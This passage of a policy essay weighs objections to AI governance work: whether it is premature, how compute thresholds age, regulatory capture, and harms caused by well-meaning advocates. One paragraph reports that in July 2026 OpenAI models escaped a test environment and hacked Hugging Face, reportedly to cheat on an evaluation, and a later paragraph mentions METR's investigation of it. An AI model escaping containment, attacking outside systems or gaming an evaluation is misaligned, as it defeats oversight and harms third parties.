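| What another experienced person adds | Nothing | One more person at work |

As the budget grows from $40 million to $150 million, the dollar score falls by almost three-quarters. A donor who relied on it would think that an extra gift still did about a quarter as much good as before, when it now does none. Someone choosing a career would infer that the field had become crowded and that they could add less by joining, but an experienced newcomer is useful at the larger budget and was not at the smaller one.

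A headcount can mislead if it includes everybody in the field. A hundred new fellows make a field look much less neglected, but they don't fix a shortage of people who can run an institute or negotiate a bill. They may worsen it for a while, because experienced people have to supervise them.

Real fields are less rigid than this example. Money can pay for training or hire an experienced lobbyist away from another industry. The source of the money also matters. Coefficient Giving says that total funding for AI safety is still too low, and that it can typically offer other donors opportunities two to five times as cost-effective as the marginal AI safety grants of Good Ventures, its largest funding partner. Coefficient wants to attract those donors, so its estimate calls for some caution. But a difference is plausible, because Good Ventures isn't well placed to support certain groups, and others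 don't want to depend on a single funder. These groups can be short of money from other donors even in a year when Coefficient expects to give away a billion dollars.

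## Is it too early for governance work?

It may be too early to pass some binding rules on AI, but that doesn't make it too early to study which rules would work or to train the people who would enforce them. Someone who calls governance work premature may mean any of three things:

- It's too early for *research*, because nobody knows what advanced AI will be like.
- It's too early to build *institutions*, such as an inspectorate with trained staff.
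- It's too early to pass *binding rules*.

Most of the evidence that governance work can come too early concerns binding rules. Suppose a legislature requires audits of every AI model above a certain size, and the law stays in force for 20 years even though size turns out to have little to do with danger. The legislature should have waited, but researchers could have used that time to find a better criterion, and a good inspectorate might have noticed the mistake. Evidence that a law was premature can therefore also be evidence that research should have started earlier.

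Research could still be premature if future AI is so unfamiliar that today's findings won't apply to it. Dafoe's account of H. G. Wells and the atomic bomb supports this concern about detailed plans, but not about training people, which Dafoe thought provided most of the value. Hiring a few officials who understand AI models also commits a government to very little.

### Collingridge's dilemma

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology, described the problem of timing in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). To avoid a technology's harmful effects, people have to know what they are and be able to change the technology. Early on, people can change it easily but don't know what it will do. By the time they know, other things have come to depend on it and "control has become costly and slow". *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (Croy, 1996) recounts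 Collingridge's example of the car. In 1908 people could easily have changed how cars were designed and used, but nobody could have predicted the air pollution. Now everyone knows about the pollution, and change is difficult.

The dilemma alone doesn't justify waiting, because waiting only exchanges one problem for the other. Collingridge advised people to make decisions where they could discover a mistake quickly and undo it cheaply. He did not expect better forecasts to solve the dilemma. Genus and Stirling's *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* lists other advice of his, such as keeping several technical options open and preferring those with low fixed costs. Collingridge distrusted projects with long lead times, large units, heavy capital costs and specialised infrastructure, and his case studies included nuclear power and the US space shuttle.

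That description fits the data centres that AI companies are now spending hundreds of billions of dollars on, so part of AI is already becoming hard to change. The models are easier to change, because a developer can retrain or withdraw one fairly quickly. But once a developer has let others download a model, nobody can recall the copies.

Croy objects that flexibility costs money, and that nobody can decide how much to buy without some forecast of what might go wrong. Someone who knew nothing about the future might as well choose at random, but Croy thinks people are rarely that ignorant. For example, the electric car was a new technology in 1990, but its effects were much easier to predict than those of the car in 1908.

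*Social Control of Technological Risks* compares the dilemma with about 40 years of experience, mostly with environmental and safety risks. It concludes that the dilemma is real but less disabling than its starkest versions imply. Countries did well when a new technology caused harm in a familiar way, such as by emitting a known pollutant. They also did well with nuclear power and aviation, where accidents are hard to predict but competent operators can build in several layers of protection. They had more trouble with newly discovered causes of harm and with broad capabilities that are hard to define.

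AI poses some familiar dangers and some less familiar ones. If a chatbot helps someone make a known pathogen, the technology is new but the danger is familiar, and governments already know how to control laboratories and materials. An AI system that escapes its developer's control would be a much less familiar danger. It may therefore be too early to write a detailed rule about loss of control, but not one about pathogens.

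The article also describes how regulation usually lags behind a technology and then catches up. For example, millions of polluting cars were on the road before governments began to clean them up. This works only if the world can recover from the harm done during the delay. People who worry about an AI catastrophe expect that it could not, which is a large part of why they find "wait and see" unconvincing.

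### The case for waiting

Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, defends "doing less". He thinks long-standing laws on fraud, injury, property and contract can deal with most new technologies, and that judges can adapt those laws case by case. Lawmakers who write a special statute early have to guess how the technology will develop. If they guess wrong, the statute may lock in early designs and protect established companies. Agencies may then leave outdated rules alone because changing them has become so slow and legally risky.

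Dickinson's cautionary example is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which Congress passed in 1986 to punish hackers, mainly those who broke into government computers. In 1996 Congress extended it to practically every computer connected to the internet. Prosecutors and private litigants then used it for purposes far from the original one, and courts have only recently narrowed it. The case is a good warning about vague wording but a weaker example of a law that nobody updates, because the 1996 update caused much of the trouble.

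Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours limited government, asks Congress for a temporary ban on certain new federal, state and local AI rules (*How a Learning Period Moratorium Can Address Premature Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, 2025). Existing laws would still apply. The ban would give small companies room to experiment and officials time to find out which problems need new rules. Thierer also wants governments to regulate what AI systems do instead of what goes into them.

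Thierer worries most about the cost of complying with many different laws. American legislators introduced more than 900 AI bills in the first three months of 2025, compared with 743 in the whole of 2024. Many of the bills define "artificial intelligence" differently. A large company can pay lawyers to sort this out, but a startup may not be able to.

The House of Representatives voted for a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws (R Street Institute, *US House Passes 10-Year Moratorium on State AI Laws*), but the Senate removed it from the bill. Ten years is a long time to spend learning, and much longer than the warning time in Dafoe's example of a laboratory close to superhuman capabilities.

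Thierer's precedents also suggest that such a pause may not end on schedule. Congress passed a moratorium on certain internet taxes in 1998, then made it permanent in 2016. In 2004 it restrained federal regulation of commercial human spaceflight, and that restraint expires in 2028. Defenders of both laws may be happy with the results, but a decision not to regulate can be as hard to reverse as a regulation.

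Neither man gives much reason to stop governance *research*. Officials wouldn't learn very much from a learning period in which nobody paid for research. In *Adam Thierer Testimony, Hearing on “AI at a Crossroads”*, Thierer (2025) told a House subcommittee that Congress needed to act promptly on a national framework for AI.

### The case for acting early

Advocates of early action start from the other half of Collingridge's dilemma. They argue that by the time the dangers are obvious, companies will have built their products and investors their fortunes around the existing way of doing things. Genus and Stirling add that competition makes this worse, because rivals put their effort into improving the established technology and stop considering alternatives.

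Thierer's *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma & Technological Determinism* (Technology Liberation Front, 2018) uses "pacing problem" to mean that innovation increasingly moves faster than law. Thierer sees this as a reason for governments to rethink how they regulate. It can also be a reason to start governance work sooner. If a law takes three years to prepare and the technology changes every year, waiting for the technology to settle may mean never passing a law. Political opportunities also close, since a minister who wants an AI bill may be out of office by the time the experts feel ready to draft one.

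Courts mostly compensate people after an injury, which is a further limitation of existing law that Dickinson's argument doesn't overcome. The prospect of a lawsuit can make a company more careful, but it works less well when the possible damage far exceeds what the company could pay, and a court can't compensate anyone for human extinction.

A simple model shows what the two sides disagree about. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a proposed rule has a 60% chance of being good, in which case it does 10 units of good a year. Otherwise it does 5 units of harm a year. In three years everyone will know which it is. Compared with waiting those three years, passing the rule now gains

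0.6 × 10 × 3 − 0.4 × 5 × *L* = 18 − 2*L*

where *L* is the number of years that a bad rule stays in force. If lawmakers repeal a bad rule as soon as they recognise it, *L* is 3 and acting now gains 12 units. If repeal takes 15 years, acting now loses 12. The two choices are equally good when *L* is nine years.

The model omits the risk that a bad rule will delay a better one, which favours waiting, and the chance of an irreversible disaster during the three years, which favours acting. But it shows why someone who has the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act in mind will want to wait, while someone who expects quick corrections won't.

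### Flynn's argument in 2017

The objection has also come from inside the field. Carrick Flynn was managing the AI strategy programme at the Future of Humanity Institute, where he had been the main recruiter for over a year, when he wrote *Personal thoughts on careers in AI policy and strategy* (2017). He argued that the field first needed "disentanglement research", his term for sorting out a subject whose basic concepts and questions are still muddled. One such task was to map how AI might develop, so that people could say which policies would help in which scenario.

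Very few people were good at this. Flynn had tried and failed, and had watched cleverer people struggle. He wrote that until they made progress, putting policy into practice was "mostly stalled".

Flynn didn't know, for example, whether a government should set up a national AI laboratory or make companies strictly liable for AI accidents. He trusted only three recommendations: fund safety research, commit to the common good, and avoid arms races. He tentatively added a fourth, that governments run joint research projects in neutral countries. Brundage commented that information might leak from big new projects, and that governments could instead subsidise existing developers who allowed inspections. With so much unsettled, Flynn thought it wise to wait, because it is hard to get a law passed soon after lobbying for its exact opposite.

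The field also lacked organisations that could employ people. The institute alone had four operations jobs to fill within months. One reviewer of Flynn's draft pointed out that the field desperately needed new institutions to house its research, but that people couldn't know which ones to build until researchers had answered more of the basic questions.

Flynn said it was "too early" only for concrete policy. He considered research urgent, and he urged people not doing research to build skills and get into influential positions. He warned that the field might later have a very narrow window in which it would need to mobilise a massive amount of talent at short notice.

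A reader replied that delay can do as much harm as a mediocre recommendation. While careful people wait, the reader argued, others with less concern for public welfare promote their own policies, and those who advise officials early tend to keep their influence. The reader mentioned China's national AI strategy, published a few months earlier. If the first laws shape later ones, as Flynn believed, this objection is a serious problem for his advice, because somebody will write the first laws anyway.

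Flynn's post now has "No longer endorsed" at the top, but Todd was still making the same diagnosis in 2021. He described the field as "at a very early stage" and short of disentanglement research.

The field has since grown to hundreds of people, and its main shortage has changed. Flynn worried that policy workers would not know what to push for. In 2025, Green-Lowe complained about policies that had no advocates, and the EU's AI Office now has legal powers but too few staff. Some of Flynn's questions remain open, including the one about strict liability, but legislators have already introduced hundreds of bills in a few months.

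### Training compute as a trigger

Compute thresholds are a good test of whether early rules settle on the wrong feature. A law with one applies to a model if its developer used more than a set number of arithmetic operations to train it.

| Rule | Threshold, operations | What follows above the threshold |
| --- | --- | --- |
| President Biden's executive order, October 2023 | 10<sup>26</sup> | Developers report to the federal government |
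| EU AI Act, 2024 | 10<sup>25</sup> | Officials presume that the model poses "systemic risk", which brings extra duties |
| California's SB-1047, vetoed in 2024 | 10<sup>26</sup>, at a cost above $100 million | Safety testing and other duties |
| California's SB-53, 2025 | 10<sup>26</sup> | Transparency duties, most of them only for companies with revenue above $500 million |

A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per parameter (an adjustable number in the model) for each token (a piece of text the model learns from). Meta trained Llama 3.1, which has 405 billion parameters, on about 15.6 trillion tokens. That works out to 3.8 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, nearly four times the EU's threshold. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 14.8 trillion tokens. V3 uses 37 billion parameters for each token, so the estimate is 3.3 × 10<sup>24</sup>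 operations, about a third of the threshold.

In DeepSeek's own tests, V3 beat the larger Llama model on most benchmarks, using less than a tenth of the computation. At the time, the EU's AI Act had been in force for less than five months.

A fixed threshold for training computation becomes outdated in two ways. Suppose the threshold is 10<sup>26</sup> operations, and better methods cut the computation needed for a given ability by a factor of three each year. An ability that took 10<sup>26</sup> operations in 2023 would then take about 3.7 × 10<sup>24</sup> in 2026, well below the threshold. Meanwhile, as their budgets grow, companies train more models above 10<sup>26</sup>, including some that are no longer among the best. A legislator worried about one dangerous ability would therefore need to lower the threshold over time, while one who wants to cover only the leading developers would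 need to raise it. A model can also do better by working longer on each answer, which a count of training operations doesn't include.

Thierer can fairly say he warned about this. SB-1047 is his example of a law aimed at the underlying power of computer systems, and the feature these laws relied on stopped tracking capability closely within a year or two.

Supporters of thresholds can reply that nobody had a better number. A developer knows roughly how much computation it will use before training starts, but it can't test a model's abilities until the model exists. A high threshold also spares the startups that Thierer is concerned about. The mistake was also correctable, since the AI Act lets the European Commission change the threshold without a new law and designate a model below it as posing systemic risk. Under California's SB-53, the computation total includes later training on top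 of an existing model.

The American order was even easier to undo. President Trump revoked it in January 2025, after 15 months. That weakens the claim that early rules are always hard to repeal, but it was a loss for anyone who wanted the reports.

### The EU's postponement

The AI Act also imposes duties on "high-risk" uses of AI. The EU has delayed the duties for uses on the Act's own list, such as hiring and credit scoring, by 16 months, from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. It has delayed those for AI inside regulated products, such as medical devices, by 12 months, from August 2027 to 2 August 2028.

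When the Commission proposed the delay in November 2025, its main reason was that the technical standards weren't ready. The Act requires a high-risk system to be accurate and robust, for example, but leaves European standards bodies to define what that means in practice. A company that follows the official standards can presume it complies with the duties they cover. The standards bodies missed their original deadline of spring 2025. The Commission also said that countries had been slow to set up enforcement authorities, and that going ahead without standards or guidance would raise companies' costs.

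Advocates of waiting can say that the EU set a compliance deadline before anyone could tell companies how to comply. Companies that prepared on time may have spent money based on guesses, and those that counted on a delay were right.

Advocates of early action can say that the standards bodies would hardly have begun this work without the Act, and that lawmakers made the correction in about eight months, before most of the duties had started. That is a very small *L* in the model above. But the correction loosened the rules and had industry's support, so it doesn't show that the EU could tighten a weak rule as quickly.

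The episode is only indirectly relevant to catastrophic risk, since most high-risk duties concern matters such as discrimination and product safety, and the EU didn't postpone the Commission's powers over the most advanced general-purpose models. But it is fairly clear evidence about institutions. In 2026 the EU lacked finished standards and working authorities, and it would have had more of both if people had started building them sooner.

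### Rules that are easier to correct

Legislators can partly choose how long their mistakes last, and reporting duties are the least burdensome way to limit them. SB-53 requires developers to report serious safety incidents to the state, but it doesn't dictate how they train models. If the duty proves pointless, companies have done some unnecessary paperwork. If it works, officials learn about dangers earlier, which eases the early shortage of knowledge that forms the first half of Collingridge's dilemma. However, reporting doesn't itself prevent any activity, and government staff have to read the reports.

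A review clause requires officials to reconsider a rule. Under SB-53, California's technology department must recommend each year whether to change the law's definitions, including the one that contains the compute threshold, but the legislature may ignore the advice. An expiry date is stronger because the rule lapses unless lawmakers renew it. However, they can keep renewing a temporary measure until they make it permanent, as Congress did with the internet tax moratorium.

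Lawmakers can also put general duties in the statute and delegate the technical details to a body that can revise them. Otherwise, a particular test might stay in the law long after engineers have abandoned it. The EU's experience shows that such a law can't work properly until the experts finish the technical details. Dickinson's complaint about slow agencies also applies, since the power to update a standard is useful only if the procedure is quick.

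The most direct answer to the trouble with compute is to base a rule on measured capabilities. For instance, a developer might have to add security once tests show that its model can help a beginner make a biological weapon. Such a rule would still cover dangerous models if training methods changed. But it needs a reliable test, and a developer that benefits from a low score shouldn't be the only one running it.

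A legislature could combine the two by requiring developers to test models above a computation threshold and basing their other duties on the results. If the threshold were somewhat too low, a few companies would have to run an unnecessary test, but they would not face the full set of obligations. A threshold set too high would still miss dangerous models, so officials would need the power to order tests of models below it.

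Demos Helsinki's *What is the Collingridge dilemma* recommends "experimental governance", in which the affected groups work together on a technology from early on and throughout its development. This would suit rules that change often, but it would require officials who know enough to argue with the companies' engineers. Croy's point about the cost of flexibility applies to all these designs, because a government has to pay for the reviewers and testers every year, even when they find nothing wrong.

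## Can governance work aim at the wrong problem or do harm?

Governance work can do harm, but the usual formula for marginal impact leaves this out. Under the formula, every extra worker helps at least a little as long as *S* is positive, because *S*/*R* is then positive. But an advocate may win a law that makes matters worse. If much of a field's work does harm, sensible people may have deliberately stayed out of it, so its small size is not a reason to join.

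Suppose, with invented numbers, that one field has 250 people, another has 100, and *S* is 1,000 in both. An extra person does 4 units of good in the larger field and 10 in the smaller one. Now suppose there is a 30% chance that her work in the smaller field backfires and does as much harm as it would otherwise have done good. Her expected impact there is

0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 10 = 4

which is what she would achieve in the larger field, so the advantage of the less crowded one has gone. Her expected impact in the smaller field depends on both the chance and the size of the harm:

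| Chance of harm | Harm half as large as the good | Equally large | Twice as large |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 8.5 | 8 | 7 |
| 30% | 5.5 | 4 | 1 |
| 50% | 2.5 | 0 | −5 |

The advantage of governance over technical safety may be much smaller than in this example. McAleese's corrected count has 1.24 technical workers for each non-technical one. At that ratio, a 10% chance that governance work does as much harm as it would otherwise do good is enough to cancel the advantage. At a ratio of two, the chance would have to be 25%.

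Technical work can backfire, and neither threshold accounts for this. A technique that makes models easier to control can also make them easier to sell, and so speed up the race between companies. If technical and governance work were equally likely to do harm, the original ratio would apply again. Nobody has measured either likelihood, so people argue about how the harm might happen.

### Does talk of catastrophe crowd out present harms?

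AI already harms people, for example when hiring software discriminates against them. Some critics think warnings about extinction draw attention away from such cases. The editors of *Nature*, quoted in *Big bang, low bar*, urged people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". Domínguez Hernández and colleagues argue that influential governance agendas can make documented social, economic and environmental harms less visible, according to the research review *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026).

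*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments, with 10,800 participants, that tested part of this claim. The researchers showed people news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate effects on society, or emphasised its benefits. Reading about catastrophe made people more worried about it but no less worried about current harms. Participants were also much more concerned about immediate risks than existential ones.

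These experiments are good evidence that worrying about one risk doesn't simply stop readers from worrying about the other. They are much weaker evidence about institutions, because they didn't test how agencies set priorities or how funders divide their grants. A reader can easily worry about both risks, but an official who spends a week investigating loss of control can't spend that week on hiring software.

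*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) examines each premise of the argument that concern about existential risk distracts from present harms, and finds the argument largely unsupported. Attention to immediate problems hasn't fallen as people have talked more about existential risk, and in some cases it has grown. That makes a large displacement unlikely, though attention to present harms might have grown faster if existential risk hadn't competed with them. The argument is most plausible within an agency with a fixed staff, such as the EU's AI Office, where the same people handle copyright and catastrophic risk.

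Someone who accepts the objection should subtract the value of the displaced work from the value of an extra person in governance. The amount depends on the job. A campaign for a whistleblower law displaces little, because the law protects employees who report discrimination as well as those who report a dangerous model. A campaign for a treaty on superintelligence displaces more, because the treaty does nothing for today's job applicants.

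### Resilience or restriction

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, think much of the field is preparing for the wrong future. *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, argues that AI will spread through society gradually, as earlier technologies did, and that people will keep control of it. On this view, inequality, mass surveillance and the decline of the free press are far more important than an AI takeover.

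In "AI as Normal Technology", Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor call a catastrophe from misaligned AI "speculative", meaning that the true risk might be zero and that research might establish whether it is. They compare it to an asteroid that astronomers in early 2025 gave a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. Whether the asteroid was on course to hit was already a fact, and more measurements settled it. Narayanan and Kapoor think the state shouldn't limit people's freedom on the basis of beliefs that reasonable people can reject.

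Their main target is what they call nonproliferation, meaning policies that limit who can obtain powerful AI. Examples are licences to build it and bans on open-weight models, which anyone can download. They make several arguments against such policies:

- The knowledge needed to build capable models is already widespread and the costs keep falling, so enforcement would have to become more and more severe.
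- If only a few companies may build advanced models, many products will depend on the same one, and a single flaw will affect them all. Worms spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s for this reason.
- Only those companies' own researchers would have the deep access to models that some safety research requires.

Some people prefer resilience, the capacity to limit the damage when something goes wrong. For example, screening orders for synthetic DNA and tracking dangerous materials would help defend against biological weapons, whether or not the attackers use AI.

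In a follow-up essay, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, Kapoor and Narayanan estimate that the most capable models are at most a few months ahead of publicly available ones. They argue that if a restriction can delay access by only that long, the urgent task is to prepare for when everyone has the capability. They object less to milder measures. They call US export controls on chips a modest intervention, and they say tests before release could give defenders time to prepare, if officials run them well.

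Much governance work is unaffected by this objection. Narayanan and Kapoor support transparency rules, incident reporting, whistleblower protections, more technical experts in government and more international cooperation. They also say that governments have neglected resilience, partly because it requires many agencies and legislators to cooperate. Someone who agrees with them should therefore expect an extra person drafting licences to do harm and an extra person designing an incident-reporting system to do good, although a headcount of AI governance would include both.

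The disagreement is mostly about whether society would get a chance to correct its mistakes. Resilience requires that chance, and a permanent loss of control would rule it out. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that some of the measures they favour, such as releasing open models, might make a superintelligence harder to control. They would pursue those measures cautiously and be ready to change course, though an open release can't be reversed.

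Narayanan and Kapoor also argued that a badly behaved system would fail tests in unimportant settings long before anyone trusted it with important ones. That became less convincing in July 2026, when OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment and hacked the AI platform Hugging Face, reportedly to find information that would help them cheat on an evaluation. The test itself led to harm outside the company. The harm was far short of a catastrophe, and OpenAI could tighten its security afterwards, which is roughly how Narayanan and Kapoor expect society to cope.

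*AI is not normal technology*, a reply to their essay, argues that a technology can be abnormal even if its effects arrive gradually at first. Its author still thinks some of their policy conclusions may be right, because an abnormal technology makes strong defences even more necessary. People who disagree about superintelligence can therefore agree on much of the governance work.

### Who benefits from a rule?

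Rules can favour the companies they are supposed to restrain. Economists call it regulatory capture when an industry, or part of it, bends regulation to its own advantage. Dickinson thinks AI is especially prone to capture because the technology changes quickly, a few companies hold most of the resources, and officials who know they lack expertise rely on those companies for it.

An old theory of regulation, "Bootleggers and Baptists", describes how sincere campaigners can help people who profit from the rules they seek. Baptists want to ban Sunday alcohol sales for moral reasons, and bootleggers quietly support the ban because it removes their competition. The R Street Institute compares AI safety advocates to the Baptists.

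California's latest audit laws are a useful test of whether governance work can aim at the wrong problem or do harm. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports that Governor Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405 on 9 September. AB 1405 creates a public registry of AI auditors and, from 2029, allows only registered auditors to audit AI systems for compliance with state law. SB 813 adds a voluntary higher tier, for which the state will approve "independent verification organizations". One of the legislators behind the laws told CBS News that industry shouldn't simply "grade its own homework".

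OpenAI endorsed both bills on the day Newsom signed them, in a post by its head of global affairs (Lehane (2026), *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*). Anthropic had asked for more in June. It wanted a law requiring developers of the most advanced models to work with independent evaluators, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wanted the government to be able to block unsafe releases.

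The laws don't seem to give the large companies much protection from competitors. Neither law requires a developer to have an audit, as Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* explains, so a startup can ignore them. The new duties fall on auditors, who must keep their reports for at least ten years and avoid conflicts of interest. If these duties protect anyone from competition, it will probably be established auditing firms.

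Audits give large developers some advantage. When someone sues a company over harm from its AI, a past audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of," the case. A rich company can afford this modest protection more easily than a small one.

The industry was also divided. *SB 813* (2026), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of the bill as amended in June, lists AI safety groups in favour and technology trade associations against. One of these, the Business Software Alliance, objected that California would have its own auditing regime while national and international standards were still developing.

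The argument about protection from competitors applies better to a different proposal. In August, OpenAI asked California to extend SB-53 so that developers would have to monitor models for serious incidents during training and testing. Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI control systems, thought the cost could create a "moat" around established developers, especially if the rules later covered more companies (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). OpenAI itself had warned Newsom a year earlier that large firms can absorb such costs but young ones often can't. Kimura added that the safeguards might be necessary anyway.

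A revenue threshold like the one in SB-53 would spare most startups. The competitors at risk would be mid-sized companies growing past it.

A company's support for a rule is weak evidence that the rule is good, because the company may think the rule is right, expect it to hurt competitors more, prefer it to something stricter, or want to look responsible after an accident. OpenAI had lobbied against SB-53 before it asked for additions. In April 2026 it backed an Illinois bill that would limit developers' liability for catastrophic harm if they met certain conditions, according to Tech Newsday's *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm* (2026).

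A company's support for a rule shows that it expects to be able to tolerate the rule. Support is more informative when the company gives it while legislators are still deciding and when the rule will cost the company money. OpenAI endorsed the audit bills after the legislature had passed them, and they require almost nothing of OpenAI, so its endorsement doesn't show that the laws are good or that the company shaped them for its own benefit.

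The 17 AI policy experts interviewed for *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* worried mainly about a different kind of capture, in which companies use their influence to get no regulation, weak regulation, or regulation that overemphasises some goals at the expense of others. In 15 of the interviews, experts mentioned agenda-setting, which means influencing which problems officials consider. AI Accountability Lab's *Big AI’s Regulatory Capture* found 249 examples of corporate influence in 100 articles published around four policy events between 2023 and 2025. This count shows that companies tried many tactics, but not how often the tactics changed a law.

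If capture happens because officials depend on companies for expertise, keeping independent experts out of governance will make it worse. The interview study recommends more technical expertise in government and civil society, and funding from outside industry. The risk of capture is therefore a reason both to be careful about which rules to support and to want more people who can examine those rules without being paid by a company.

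### Could governance concentrate power?

A government with the power to stop a dangerous AI project could also stop a harmless one it disliked. Kapoor and Narayanan argue in their follow-up that officials would need continuing authority over which models people may release, and perhaps which research they may publish, to enforce nonproliferation properly. New technologies will keep raising the same issue, so powers created in response to one danger could become permanent.

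They give three signs that an intervention is extraordinary and needs a stronger justification. It restricts people because of expected rather than demonstrated harm, it burdens people who aren't directly responsible for the harm, or it bypasses normal government through emergency declarations or executive orders. Most proposals against AI catastrophe have at least the first sign, because their supporters want to act before the harm is demonstrated. SB 813 and AB 1405 largely avoid the other two, since the legislature passed both bills and developers can choose to skip an audit. A presidential decree on which models companies could release would have all three.

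California may soon go further. Nine days after signing the laws, Newsom ordered a state agency to work with national experts and report by 16 November on stronger measures. These include independent verifiers inside frontier developers and a government-verified "kill switch" for their models. The switch might prevent a disaster, but a governor could also threaten to use it against a company that had opposed him. Much would depend on who could order a shutdown and how quickly a court could review the order.

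Lehane argues, in reply to this kind of worry, that power is already concentrated because frontier developers largely set their own rules, and that democratic standards and independent checks would spread it out. He speaks for one of those developers, but his point is a good one. The choice is often between leaving power with a few companies under little outside control and having a government share it, and the public has some control over the government through elections and courts.

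Legislators can also divide a new power between branches of government. The June draft of SB 813 would have created a seven-member commission to set audit standards, and the governor would have appointed five of its members. Encode, an advocacy group, wanted the legislature to appoint some members so that no branch had too much influence, and the bill's author agreed to let it appoint two. The California Chamber of Commerce objected that no seven people could know enough to judge AI standards in every industry. Changes like Encode's are easy to make, but someone has to do the governance work of reading a draft closely enough to ask for them.

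Narayanan and Kapoor favour dividing power among several regulators because it avoids relying on one regulator's judgement, but they think it is one of the measures that could make a superintelligence harder to control. A developer might also move to whichever regulator is most lenient. People who fear a takeover by AI and people who fear an overbearing state therefore want different institutions, and we can't tell which group is right by counting how many people work on governance.

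### Mistakes by people who mean well

Governance workers can do harm even if no company or government abuses its power. In its guide to working in the US government, 80,000 Hours warns that they may tie AI safety to one political camp, give the impression that someone has the risks under control, or suppress very beneficial technology. It adds that mistakes in government are much harder to reverse than a misguided think-tank report, and that most colleagues there will have other priorities.

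**Politicising safety** makes it easier for opponents to dismiss. Narayanan and Kapoor say that sceptics of catastrophic risk came together as a camp in 2024, especially during the fight over California's SB-1047. Some were companies protecting their interests, but others were scholars and advocates who thought the government was exceeding its authority on the basis of unconvincing arguments. The campaign for the bill may have helped to unite its opponents. It also helped to produce SB-53, so even in hindsight it is hard to say whether the campaign did more good than harm.

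The damage hasn't gone very far among voters. In the Annenberg survey, majorities of both Democrats and Republicans thought the government had done too little about AI. A clumsy partisan campaign by some advocates could lose that bipartisan support for everyone else in the field.

**False assurance** is a particular danger with audits. Suppose a strict audit law would cut the risk of a catastrophe by 20% and a lenient one by 5%. The lenient law is better than no law, but if legislators pass it, assume the problem is solved and drop a strict law that had a 50% chance of passing, they have given up an expected 10% reduction to get 5%.

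An audit can also look more independent than it is. METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack used about $400,000 in free computing credits from OpenAI, according to a news summary on the California State Senate website. The investigators also used a model from the same family as one that took part in the attack. This doesn't show that METR's findings were wrong, and a small nonprofit might not have been able to afford the work otherwise. But a reader told only that an independent group investigated would trust the result too much. AB 1405 forbids audits in which a financial interest would reasonably be expected to impair the auditor's objectivity, so officials will have to decide whether free credits count as such an interest.

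**Blocking valuable uses** is harder to notice, because nobody sees the products that a rule prevented. In the follow-up essay, Kapoor and Narayanan recall that the US government once restricted exports of encryption software and proposed guaranteeing itself a way to read private messages. Officials correctly feared that criminals would use encryption to hide from the police, but they had no good way to estimate what everyone else would do with it. Courts and later administrations undid the restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping.

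*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues against a central government regulator. It points out that AI threatens the income of many established groups, including lawyers, health care providers and media companies. If a regulator were created to prevent catastrophes, those groups could lobby it to protect their income. It might then refuse to allow a cheap medical chatbot, perhaps long after its founders had left.

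80,000 Hours advises people to rule out plans that could do a lot of harm, get training, learn from others in the field, and take on projects that match their abilities. In the example at the start of this section, someone who recognised a third of the harmful projects in advance and dropped them would raise her expected impact from 4 units to 5, or to 7 if she recognised and dropped them all. A small field may therefore gain more from an experienced colleague who can spot a bad bill than from another enthusiastic recruit.

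### Donors and their influence

Donors face the same problem. Suppose five donors independently consider a harmful project, and each has a 20% chance of mistaking it for a good one. The chance that at least one of them funds it is 1 − 0.8<sup>5</sup>, or about 67%. Adding funders makes a field less dependent on one organisation's opinion, but it also makes it more likely that someone will fund a harmful project.

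The Survival and Flourishing Fund has begun to ask for outside opinions on such cases. In 2026, according to Manifund, its organisers invited nine participants to a panel to review 30 to 35 proposed grants whose balance of good and harm was in dispute. The panel can't veto a grant. The organisers also say they don't want to recommend money for work that would foreseeably inflame and coarsen public discussion of AI.

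Critics object more broadly to donors paying for policy staff in Washington. Politicians have little time to study AI and rely on people they trust, so whoever pays those people may gain influence that no voter approved. The objection is more serious when the donors share one view of AI or have financial ties to companies that a law would affect.

Coefficient Giving has dealt with the financial part of the problem by giving its shares to the Against Malaria Foundation. On 22 October 2026 it stated that this is the default for its own and Good Ventures' stakes in AI and biosecurity companies. Manifund reports that the charity's website puts the expected investments at hundreds of millions of dollars by the end of 2027. Coefficient can't profit from shares it has given away, though its staff may still be pleased when a charity they support benefits from them.

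Donors who give away their shares and have no financial interest can still spread their ideas by funding many advisers in Washington who worry about extinction and focus less on discrimination or jobs. Refusing the money could leave politicians more dependent on company lobbyists, who have both a viewpoint and a financial interest. Public money for technical advisers would be better. Until Congress provides it, donors can at least disclose whose salaries they pay and support people who disagree with them.
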